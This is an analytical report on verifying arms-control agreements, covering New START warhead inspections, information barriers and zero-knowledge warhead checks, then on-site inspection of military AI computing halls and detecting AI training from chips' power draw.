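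The inspectors then watch the top of the silo from no more than 50 metres away while the staff open the door. They keep it in view until the staff have removed the missile's front section, which holds the warheads. Russian officers must show that any vehicle or container passing through the area holds no reentry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere. Each inspector may look into the silo for up to three minutes to confirm that the whole front section is gone.

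A truck takes the missile's front section to a building that the inspectors have already searched for spare warheads, and they keep it in sight on the way. Inside, Russian staff remove the nose cone and cover the warheads while the inspectors watch or seal the exits. A cover may be soft, hard or a combination. The inspectors can examine it beforehand, and measure it if it has a fixed shape, but it hides the warhead's exact shape.

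Finally, the inspectors enter, and each has up to 15 minutes to view the front section from no more than five metres away and count the covered cones. Russia's declaration is correct if there are three cones and false if there are four. Neither side reveals anything about how the warheads work.

### The neutron check on other objects

A front section may also carry objects that are not warheads, such as decoys. If Russian officers declare an object non-nuclear, they must convince the inspectors, and they may choose to do so with a neutron detector. They first take two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile and average them. If *B* is the average count, the highest acceptable reading for the object is

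*B* + 4√*B*

rounded up to a whole number. With a background of 100 counts, the limit is 140. The officers then either move the object at least 50 metres from the front section or shield the detector from the warheads. The inspectors pick a spot on the object and the distance to the detector, between 7 centimetres and 2 metres. The object passes if the average of two readings is at or below the limit.

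The factor of four makes false alarms rare. Random counts with an average of *B* have a standard deviation of √*B*, and averaging two readings reduces it to √(*B*/2). The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of √(*B*/2 + *B*/2), or √*B*. A harmless object would exceed the limit only if chance made this difference four standard deviations too high, which happens about once in 30,000 tests.

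A plutonium warhead would fail the neutron test by a wide margin. Four kilograms of weapons plutonium gives off roughly 240,000 neutrons a second. At one metre, a detector with the minimum sensitivity that the annex requires of Russian equipment would register about 3,800 of them in 100 seconds. The method is much less effective at detecting a warhead made only with uranium, which gives off few neutrons.

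This inspection does not show that the three covered cones are real warheads. That did not matter under New START, because a dummy warhead counted towards the limit just like a real one, and a state had no reason to declare weapons it did not have.

### The end of New START

New START inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia then refused inspections and stopped the required data exchanges, although both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, calls what remained a "hollow shell". Satellites could still be used to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside each missile's nose.

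New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had used its one permitted five-year extension in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The INF Treaty had ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats. No treaty now limits the two countries' nuclear arsenals, the largest in the world, or lets either government inspect the other's.

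Nothing has replaced New START. In the week it expired, American and Russian negotiators agreed to start new talks quickly, but Washington wanted China included and China refused, according to *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (Africanews 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In November, the American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, according to *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (RIA Novosti 2026). Three days later, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but neither their statement nor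 the ambassador's gives anyone a right to inspect a base.

The inspections stopped because relations collapsed, and better detectors would not have kept them going. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter essay about lessons for AI, Panda (2026) concludes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political and expects the same for AI. Albertson still thinks a new treaty makes sense, but would base it on inspections and shared information instead of numerical limits.

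### Why checking a real warhead is harder

Under a treaty to dismantle warheads, a state could cheat by handing over convincing fakes, letting inspectors watch their destruction, and keeping the real weapons. Counting covered cones would no longer be enough, and inspectors would have to confirm that each object was a warhead.

Inspectors could measure the radiation from a warhead, but a good measurement reveals too much. In July 1989 American scientists placed a germanium detector, which measures the energy of gamma rays precisely, near a cruise missile on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. Fetter and colleagues (1990) reported in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that the spectrum showed plutonium and enriched uranium in the warhead. A full spectrum can also give clues to the proportions of isotopes and the materials around them, which help a rival work out the design.

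Laboratories developed information barriers, which measure something secret and reveal only the answer to an agreed question. The detector and its computer sit inside a shielded box with no radio or other outside connection. The inspectors see only a green or red light, and the box erases the measurement.

An attribute check tests for general properties of a warhead, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium. It needs no secret reference data, and the parties can choose thresholds loose enough to reveal little about any particular design. But a plain lump of the right plutonium would also pass.

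A template check compares the object with a measurement of a known warhead, much as INF inspectors compared canisters with the SS-25 benchmark. It is harder to fool, because a fake has to match the original's pattern of radiation. But a detailed template is itself secret, so it must be kept where neither side can read or alter it alone. The inspectors also need good reason to believe that the warhead used to make the template was genuine. They might take it from a randomly chosen deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to fill its deployed missiles with dummies just to deceive inspectors.

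### The Trilateral Initiative

Diplomats took attribute checks most seriously between 1996 and 2002. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear material, worked on a way for the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning its secret shape or exact composition.

One design tested whether plutonium was present, whether there was enough of it, and whether it was weapons-grade. To pass the last test, the plutonium had to contain no more than one part of the isotope plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239. One detector counted neutrons that arrived close together, which indicate the mass, and another measured gamma rays, which indicate the isotopes. The device combined the results and lit a lamp for each test. American scientists showed Russian officials a related system at Los Alamos in August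 2000. It tested six attributes, including the plutonium's age and whether it was metal or oxide.

Technical work on the Trilateral Initiative continued for years after the diplomacy stopped. Russia's weapons laboratory at Sarov built a working attribute system and demonstrated it in 2009. Shea and Rockwood (2015), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, describe how the parties drafted a model agreement and then let it lapse. Neither Russia nor the United States ever placed weapons plutonium under the new arrangements. Engineers showed that they could build an information barrier, but they never tested one in a real inspection under the initiative.

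### The British and Norwegian exercises

Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway studied whether Norwegian inspectors could check that Britain had dismantled a warhead without learning how to make one. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping any such country acquire them.

The two countries swapped roles for the main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009. Norwegians played a fictional nuclear state, while British officials acted as inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. The "warhead" was a mock-up with a radioactive cobalt source instead of plutonium. The inspectors followed it through dismantlement, using seals, cameras and managed access to make sure nobody replaced it. A jointly designed information barrier measured the gamma rays and showed a green light if it recognised the cobalt. In a second exercise in 2010, Britain hosted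 and Norwegians inspected.

The exercises supported the idea that inspectors could keep track of an object through a sensitive building while the hosts protected their secrets. But the team could not show that the object was a real warhead, and checking for cobalt is much easier than checking for plutonium. The participants were also allies who wanted the exercise to succeed, so neither had much reason to sabotage the box.

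### A measurement that never contains the secret

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a template check that needs no computer to protect the result. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Similar proofs exist for computations.

One method of checking a warhead sends a beam of neutrons through the object towards an array of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets, and a neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. This would normally record a crude picture of the inside of the warhead. To prevent this, the inspected state puts bubbles into the tubes beforehand, in a pattern that is the exact negative of the picture.

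Say that the parties agree on a final total of 10,000 bubbles per detector, and that 3,000 neutrons normally register behind one part of the warhead. The state secretly preloads that detector with about 7,000 bubbles. After the measurement it contains

7,000 + 3,000 = 10,000

The total is the same at every point, so a genuine warhead produces a blank image. If the state varies the preload at random in the same way that neutron counts vary, the inspectors can't learn anything about the warhead even from the scatter in the totals. The standard deviation is √10,000, or 100, whatever the warhead looks like. If a fake lets 3,500 neutrons through at that point, the total is 10,500, which is five standard deviations too high, and the inspectors would notice.

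A cheating state could prepare a special set of detectors for its fake. Inspectors counter this by choosing at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test. If the sets differ, the state has a 1 in 2 chance of guessing correctly each time. After five independent rounds, its chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32.

Glaser and colleagues tested the method in computer simulations of an unclassified test object made of metals, graphite and plastic, and found that it could detect the removal of part of a tungsten ring. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe et al., 2016) describes a later laboratory version that distinguished different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes without revealing the reference arrangement. Nobody is publicly known to have tried the method on a real warhead.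 It also needs a genuine warhead as a reference, and the state must align each object very accurately, because a small shift could make a real warhead look like a fake.

### Equipment that both sides can trust

The inspected state and the inspectors both need to trust the same instrument. The state fears that a foreign device might store the measurement or send it out, while the inspectors fear that a device supplied by the state might show a green light for any object, perhaps when someone presses a hidden switch. Whichever side last had the equipment to itself could have altered it.

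Inspectors under the nuclear treaties counted and measured secret weapons with simple detectors that both sides checked repeatedly. Under the INF Treaty, the inspectors brought three neutron detectors into the country, and the inspected state chose one to buy. The state had 30 days to take that detector apart and decide whether to permit the model. It could then partly dismantle the other two without damaging them. The inspectors retested those two before use, in case the dismantling had changed anything, and kept them between visits in sealed containers in a room that neither side could open alone.

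New START used much the same procedure. The measured sensitivity of the inspectors' own detectors had to be within 15 percent of the laboratory value marked on the device. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) shows that even replacing an old model took some effort, as Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, designed and tested new neutron detectors before inspectors first used them in Russia. These instruments only counted neutrons from objects that the inspected state had declared non-nuclear, so a leak of information would have revealed little.

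An information barrier is much harder to share. Once it has measured a real warhead, the state will not let the inspectors take it home, because its memory might still contain secrets, so they cannot examine the device that produced their result. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take away for examination. This works against tampering with a few devices, but it does not expose a flaw in the common design that neither side's engineers have noticed.

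Some researchers have tried to make the electronics simple enough to inspect completely. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The chip's designers would not have thought of sabotaging a future warhead inspection. It has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to examine under a microscope, and it is fast enough to compare a simple gamma-ray spectrum with a template.

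After three decades of work, laboratories can build information barriers and demonstrate them to foreign visitors. Allies have designed one together and used it on a mock weapon. But no rival governments are publicly known to have agreed that a particular barrier both kept secrets from leaking and gave accurate results, and then relied on it to check a real warhead under a treaty. These barriers were also much simpler than the hardware in a computing hall, where a single H100 chip has about 80 billion transistors.

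## Inspecting a military computing hall

Inspectors could count the servers at the reference site much as they once counted missiles, but they would find it far harder to learn what the servers had been computing.

Many of the best technical tools for verifying limits on AI development do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centers can often make up for their absence. Granting that access is harder for a defence ministry than for a company, because it is the concession the ministry least wants to make.

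### The fence, the floor plan and the power supply

Suppose the reference site is on an air base. The host state has declared the site, but another state suspects that somebody there has trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. The two states agree on a perimeter that encloses the hall but leaves out the runway and hangars, and inspectors watch the exits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let them inspect both people and vehicles leaving a suspected site, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts people and private cars.

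Inspectors watching the exits can confirm that no one has trucked out servers, but they can't rule out that someone has carried out a model on a memory card. If they found a card, they would have to read it to learn whether it held prohibited model weights or classified material such as a list of targets. The state could avoid this problem by requiring staff to leave all storage devices inside. With or without that rule, the inspectors would learn when shifts change and roughly how many people work there.

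The inspectors then measure the rooms, compare them with the floor plan, and ask about any space the plan does not explain, such as a three-metre gap between two walls. This can rule out a hidden server room inside the perimeter, but a rival could also use the plan to locate the cooling plant and the thickest walls, which would help it plan an air strike.

The power supply limits how much hardware the building can run. An H100 draws 700 watts, according to Scher and colleagues, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. The inspectors trace each feeder cable, transformer and backup generator. If the supply could support 20 megawatts, they would look for more machines. Tracing the supply would also show them which substation an attacker should target. The size of the supply doesn't show what the chips are doing, although continuous measurements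 of the current might.

### Network cables

The inspectors also need to find every network cable that enters the hall, because the hall's chips could be contributing to a training run spread over several sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) assumes, as a precaution, that states will be able to train large models this way with little loss of efficiency.

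Cutting all outside connections, known as an air gap, would probably make a hall easier to check, but Harack and colleagues warn that blocking every signal is hard because data can also leave by radio, by sound or with a member of staff. A hall that serves commanders elsewhere will need some connection. Staff can cover the labels on its cables and hide where they lead, but inspectors must still see how many cables there are and how much data they can carry. That gives a rival an idea of how heavily the armed forces depend on the hall.

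An inspector can learn more about training from the cables between the servers than from anything else in view. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights, while chips that answer questions in text send out very little data. Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow one to the outside. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code.

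At the reference site, a group of 128 chips fills 16 servers. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, the group would need 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, compared with 2.9 days for the whole hall. Its memory holds about 10 terabytes, enough for a model with trillions of weights, so the military could still run large models. But the group could reach the draft's 10^23 FLOP ceiling for post-training in 23 days. Training methods that need less communication between groups would weaken the limit further. The military also could not use the whole hall for one large permitted job, such as a weather simulation.

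### Chips and serial numbers

An inspector walking the aisles can count 1,250 servers in an hour or two, but staff have to slide a server out and remove its lid to show that it holds eight chips of the declared type. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors look for a random sample of the chips listed in a register instead of examining every one.

Inspectors can match the chips in the hall to that register by serial number. Scher and colleagues propose that each state list its chips' serial numbers, where they exist, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. An unlisted chip would then be evidence of a breach, as an unlisted missile was under New START. The numbers also stop a state from showing inspectors the same chips at two halls in successive weeks.

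Someone can copy a label, however, and if inspectors read the numbers electronically, the readings pass through the inspected state's computers. Inspectors also cannot confirm that a chip's circuits match its published design. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Serial numbers can also reveal where a state buys its chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If some of them ended up in a Chinese military hall, their serial numbers could help American investigators find the seller. Giving the register only to the treaty body would not prevent this, because the draft requires that body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China.

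### Seals, cameras and repairs

The inspectors' count is valid only for the day of the visit unless they can detect later changes to the hardware. Before leaving, they put numbered seals on the racks and install cameras that cover the aisles and doors but not the operators' screens. A broken seal or a gap in the recording means someone may have changed the hardware.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that monitoring equipment should be tamper-evident, as in the IAEA's inspections, rather than tamper-proof, as the draft treaty calls for its cameras to be. A state can break tamper-evident equipment but cannot hide having done so, which is a more realistic aim in a building that the state controls. If a seal breaks on one rack, the inspectors recount that rack, but they have to recount the whole hall if all the cameras fail for a day.

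Staff would often have to break the seals to make repairs. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, they would replace about ten a week. Harack and colleagues would have an inspector supervise replacements, because staff could use a replacement to add hidden hardware. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction, so a state cannot report chips as broken and then use them elsewhere. The inspectors would learn how often the hall's equipment fails and how quickly the state can find spares, which a military would rather keep secret.

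### Choosing servers at random

Opening all 1,250 servers would take a long time and interrupt the hall's work, so the inspectors open a random sample. They look for alterations such as unregistered chips, a hidden transmitter or a faster network card than the state declared.

Neither side should control the draw. Each could secretly write down a number from 1 to 1,250. They would then reveal their numbers simultaneously and add them, subtracting 1,250 if the total exceeds 1,250. The result is the number of the server to inspect, and neither side can control it without knowing the other's number. They would repeat the draw for each server they need to select, skipping any already chosen.

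If the hall has *N* servers, of which *K* are altered, and the inspectors open *n*, their chance of finding at least one altered server is

1 − [(*N* − *K*)/*N* × (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *K* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)]

Each fraction is the chance that the next server inspected is unaltered, given that all the earlier ones were. Their product is the chance of missing every altered server.

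| Altered servers | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one | Time for their chips to reach 10^23 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 (504 chips) | About 57 | 5.7 days | 57 days |
| 12 (96 chips) | About 275 | 30 days | 301 days |
| 1 (8 chips) | 1,188 | About a year | Nearly 10 years |

Small groups of altered servers are hard to find, but they are also slow. A sample of 275 servers seems a reasonable compromise, since it would probably expose a group of 12 altered servers, and a group that size would need a month to reach even the post-training ceiling. If each check took half an hour, four teams working in parallel would finish in about 34 hours, compared with about seven hours for a sample of 57. Each check would also take eight chips out of service and might interrupt any model running across several servers.

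These figures are correct only if every check of an altered server detects the alteration. If checks detected it only half the time, 57 checks would have about a 77 percent chance of exposing at least one of the 63 altered servers, instead of 95 percent. If the state had run its forbidden training on ordinary, registered servers, opening all 1,250 would reveal nothing wrong.

### Interviews

Technicians and electricians are probably more useful to question than analysts, because they know fewer secrets and inspectors can check their answers. If a technician remembers replacing 40 network cards in March, inspectors can check that against the repair log and the broken seals. The state might let staff use numbers instead of names, since a foreign intelligence service would value a list of people with access to the hall.

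Researchers disagree about how much interviews can achieve. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower protection programmes are likely to work and can test many kinds of claim. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can keep the people who know about a breach away from inspectors, threaten their families, or choose loyal staff for secret work. They expect whistleblower programmes to be useful in open settings such as academic research, but not in militaries or secret government projects. Their view fits the reference site better, because everyone who works there has passed a security check and has a career to lose.

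### Why managed access works less well

Covering the missile part and logging off the computers in the chemical example barely hindered the inspectors, because neither could have made nerve agent. In a computing hall, the inspectors need to examine the same machines that hold the secrets. They cannot count the chips if staff cover the racks. If staff instead log off and stop the work, the inspectors find 10,000 idle chips and cannot tell what they were running an hour earlier.

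Some of the same protections still make sense. Staff can clear papers from the control room, switch off its screens and cover labels that show which agencies use which racks. Random selection suits a computing hall better than a chemical laboratory, because the servers look alike and do similar work. But these measures only help inspectors examine the hardware without seeing secrets.

The inspectors also have no equivalent of the wipe samples used to detect chemical weapons production, which can leave traces in drains, air ducts and waste that are still detectable days later. A finished computation may leave no trace. The next job overwrites the chips' working memory, and turning off the power erases it. If the saved files are encrypted, deleting a short key makes them unreadable. Logs may survive, but the state can edit them unless it locked their contents in some way while the computation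 was running.

### Five days' warning

The chemical treaty's 12 hours' notice and 108-hour deadline for entry would give the state five days, in which the reference site could perform

4 × 10^18 × 120 × 3,600 ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

It could begin a forbidden run after hearing of the inspection, finish it in 2.9 days, and have two days left to copy the weights and erase the evidence.

| Rule | Latest entry after the minimum notice | What the reference site could perform by then |
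|---|---|---|
| Chemical treaty, undeclared site | 120 hours | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chemical treaty, declared development laboratory | 48 hours | 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Chemical treaty, declared weapons store | 39 hours | 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| MIRI draft, challenge inspection | 24 hours | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP |

Even the 24 hours that Scher and colleagues would allow is more than three times as long as the reference site needs to exceed the post-training limit. It may also be nearly enough to exceed the main limit. In their own calculations, they assume that chips use a coarser 8-bit number format and reach 50 percent of their peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days.

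The 24 hours also start only when the draft's Executive Council calls for the inspection, which it must do unanimously. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a challenge inspection of its own hall. Under the chemical treaty, an accused state has no vote on the inspection.

A shorter deadline would reduce how much forbidden work a site could do after the warning, but it would not preserve evidence of earlier work, because an operator can stop a training run and delete the encryption keys to its files within minutes. To prevent this, inspectors would have to arrive without warning, and no military base is likely to agree to admit foreigners without notice.

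### Permanent monitoring

Scher and colleagues propose continuous on-site monitoring of declared halls, so that inspectors would not have to arrive in time to catch a breach. They note that the IAEA already collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each of its commercial nuclear power plants.

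These examples show that permanent monitoring is practical on a large scale, but not that a military would accept it from a rival. The American inspectors work for their own government, and the IAEA mainly watches civilian sites. The monitors who lived beside missile factories under the INF Treaty are a closer precedent, but they stayed at the gate. At a computing hall, monitors at the gate could see new chips arrive but not what the chips inside were doing.

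Foreign inspectors living on the air base would notice if extra staff came in at night or the commander suddenly cancelled leave. Cameras could reveal the same things even if no inspectors lived there, so the state might keep the recordings on site and release them only after an agreed delay. For checks on inference, Harack and colleagues suggest a similar delay that the two sides could shorten as they gained confidence. But with a 30-day delay on the recordings, inspectors might not see that someone had rewired the hall until nearly four weeks after a forbidden run had finished.

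### Putting AI halls somewhere else

Many of these difficulties would be smaller if the hall were not on an air base. Harack and colleagues advise states to start keeping AI data centers away from sensitive assets now, especially advanced weapons and the plants that make or maintain them. Otherwise, a future treaty might require states to move the equipment quickly, or the secrecy of the neighbouring buildings might make inspection impossible. Scher and colleagues also recommend that states try not to mix AI chips with unrelated computers in the same hall, though they accept that this could cause more trouble than it saves.

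Moving the hall would protect the air base's secrets, but the prompts, weights and target lists inside the hall would be as exposed as before. The armed forces would have to pay for another building with its own guards and power supply. They would also depend on long cables to the new site, which an enemy could cut, and might lose the protection of a hardened bunker.

A separate hall at a declared address is also easier to attack. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, because other states could disable the chips more easily if the owner broke the treaty. Their draft allows military action against such sites as a last resort. A defence ministry would worry that an enemy could use the address to attack the hall in a war unrelated to the treaty.

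Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centers built in containers, which a military could move to secret locations after inspectors had checked them. If each container held ten racks of 72 chips, the reference site would fill 14 containers. Each container would need about 500 kilowatts for its chips alone if they drew as much power as H100s. The military would have to hide the power supply and the heat as well as the container. It would also have to bring containers back for repairs or let inspectors travel to the secret location.

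### Less access for sensitive halls

Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. Their rules would apply to any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. They list all supercomputers as an example, which would include those that simulate nuclear explosions. The draft therefore lets the treaty body handle sensitive halls differently, with more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security when foreigners do enter.

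This would reduce the military's exposure, but it relies on the least developed technology at the sites where cheating is most worrying. Scher and colleagues say that current remote monitoring probably has flaws that a chip's owner could exploit, and that inspectors will need to be present until something better exists. States would also have a reason to label as many halls as they can as sensitive. According to the draft's commentary, other parties may see the special treatment as unfair, particularly if their own commercial data centers have to admit inspectors every day.

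### Switching off chips that inspectors cannot check

If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the draft treaty requires the owner to power off the chips, and inspectors or approved equipment must keep checking that they stay off. At the reference site, staff would open the circuit breakers and disconnect the racks' power cables. The inspectors would seal the breaker cabinets, and a meter on the supply would confirm that no current was flowing.

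Keeping chips powered off offers a better combination of assurance and secrecy than any other measure. A chip without power cannot train a model or run an agent, so inspectors do not need to know what it was used for. Staff could also remove every storage drive before the inspectors arrived.

The inspectors would still have to notice quickly if someone turned the power back on, because the hall could pass the post-training limit in about seven hours. The state could instead switch off only part of the hall, but the hall would still reach 10^24 FLOP in 5.8 days with half of its chips running.

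If the hall were shut down, the military would lose all the work done there, including intelligence analysis and support for commanders. A rival would know exactly when this happened and could take advantage of it, so neither side would want to go first. In a war, the state would probably break the seals and switch the hall back on. The treaty body might also be unable to order a shutdown in the United States or China, the two countries that matter most, because the draft lets them veto its decisions.

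## Detecting training from electric power

If a military data hall stays switched on, inspectors need a way to check what its chips are computing without reading the data. One way is to measure the current the chips draw, which rises and falls with their workload. Engineers call physical traces like this side channels, and other examples include heat and radio emissions.

The sensor can be a loop clamped around a power cable. It measures the magnetic field of the current and has no connection to the chip's memory or the hall's network, so it cannot copy weights or prompts directly. The inspectors can own and seal it, and the inspected state cannot falsify its readings by altering the chip's software. The evidence for this method so far comes from laboratory tests and simulations.

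### Why training and inference draw power differently

Each step of training includes two stages that inference lacks. After running the model, the chip works backwards through it to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as running it. The chip then updates the weights, which moves a lot of data but needs little arithmetic, so its power draw briefly dips.

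When many chips train one model, they pause in every step to exchange results. Their power use falls at the same moment and rises again when the next step begins. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) bases its simulations on published figures, in which power falls by about 30 percent roughly once a second.

Inference usually has no such shared rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and vary in length. A chip draws more power while it processes a prompt than while it generates the answer, because during generation it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Power measurements would not help enforce a ban on agents, because agents run on ordinary inference.

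The shared rhythm matters more as the number of chips grows. Suppose each of the reference site's 10,000 chips draws 700 watts and drops by 30 percent, or 210 watts. If they all train one model, the drops add up:

10,000 × 210 W = 2.1 MW

If each chip's power varies by the same amount independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically varies by only

√10,000 × 210 W = 21 kW

### From the chip's cable to the facility meter

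A sensor on the chip's own supply cable gives the most detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took 10 million readings a second but found almost all of the signal at frequencies below 20,000 cycles a second. Their method was nearly as accurate with 38,000 readings a second, so it doesn't need specialized equipment.

A sensor on a server's cable measures eight chips together, along with the server's other processors, memory and fans. The server's power supply also smooths out the fastest changes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) measured a similar loss of detail on a desktop computer by comparing the chip's own power reading with a smart plug at the wall. In ordinary use, the wall reading rose by 0.97 watts for every extra watt at the chip, but estimates based on this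 relationship were typically off by 38 watts. However, the plug detected extra power that some disguised workloads used elsewhere in the computer, which the chip's reading missed.

A meter for the whole facility will probably detect little more than the one-second cycle, mixed with the power used for cooling and other jobs. If the meter reports the average over each second, it will miss that cycle too, because every reading will cover one full cycle of high and low power and all the readings will be alike.

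The site's own equipment may also remove the cycle, for reasons other than hiding training. Sudden swings in a data center's power can damage transformers and generators, and *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to smooth them by storing energy in the racks. In *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a prototype that handles 10 kilowatts uses $3,500 of parts. At that price per kilowatt, parts for the reference site's chips would cost about $2.5 million. Smoothing may become common, because *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites recommendations for grid-connection rules that would limit such swings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) also reports a software program that completely removed the training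 pulses from a large cluster's power.

Inspectors could respond by putting their sensor between the chips and the energy store. They could also measure the power flowing in and out of the store. Kimpson and colleagues point out that this flow has to follow the same cycle as the chips. If the store is inside the racks, the sensor would have to be closer to the chips than a defence ministry might like.

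| Position of the sensor | Sensors at the reference site | What it loses | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's supply cable | 10,000 | Current that reaches the chip by another route | Tests on one H200 chip |
| Server's power cable | 1,250 | Fast changes, and the separate signal of each chip | A smart plug on a desktop computer |
| Facility's power supply | One for each feeder cable | Nearly everything except the one-second cycle | Simulations |

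### Tests on single chips

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings. They ran inference and three kinds of training on each of 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights. They also recorded 25 non-AI cases, such as sorting numbers, copying data and sitting idle. They trained a program on some of the recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. It classified 97 percent of recordings correctly when tested on models that were not among its examples, whereas always answering "training" would have been correct 55 percent of the time. However, the inference recordings covered only models processing prompts, not generating answers.

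Rahman and Tajdari recorded, once a second, nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, with up to eight chips working together. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and misclassified about 3 percent of the other work as training. But the readings pass through hardware and software that the inspected state controls, so the result holds only if the state cannot falsify them.

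Both teams also disguised training as other work, which lowered some detection rates. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises that were not among their program's examples. The program caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of them and between 48 and 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a check for the weight update raised the fourth rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 percent for their hardest disguises, which they designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version of their program worked.

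Inspectors don't need examples of disguised training if they check for permitted work instead. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 24 November 2026) tested this approach. The state declares what work a chip will do, and inspectors record the chip's supply current during that work. A monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current departs from the recording.

Kimpson used one H200 and a small model with 168 million weights, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. On the main test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes among ordinary inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted towards the result, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began, so those detections are weaker evidence that the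 monitor works.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. Undeclared programs unrelated to AI kept the alarm on 99.8 percent of the time. Kimpson also tried two programs published by Gargiulo and Kulp that look specifically for training, but they did not transfer well to Kimpson's recordings. One labelled all the declared prompt reading as training, and the other completely missed one hidden training run.

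### Errors in the reference recording

For Kimpson's method to work, inspectors need to record reference data over several sessions and include every kind of permitted activity. When Kimpson made references from four minutes of inference on a single day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. In one test Kimpson recorded the chip only while it was writing answers, and the monitor was then in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle, which would make it useless, although inspectors would notice the problem.

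A faulty reference recording can make the monitor miss training without any sign of a problem. With one such recording, the monitor missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so its results looked the same as they would at an honest site. Inspectors can test the alarm by running known training on the chip, but Kimpson found that a monitor can pass this test and still miss other hidden training.

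The inspectors therefore need to control what the chip does while they record it. This resembles the problem of proving that a reference warhead is genuine. It is difficult at a secret site because the state will not want inspectors to supervise its classified work, and a recording of a harmless substitute might not match what the hall runs the next day.

### Simulations of a facility meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for the one-second cycle in the power draw of a whole facility. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated a hall running one large job, either training or inference, with several small training jobs in the background.

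The cycle is hard to follow because it speeds up and slows down, for example when a chip overheats. The program cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies in each piece. It then looks for the strongest path from piece to piece along which the frequency changes only gradually. Training produces a continuous path, while inference produces scattered peaks.

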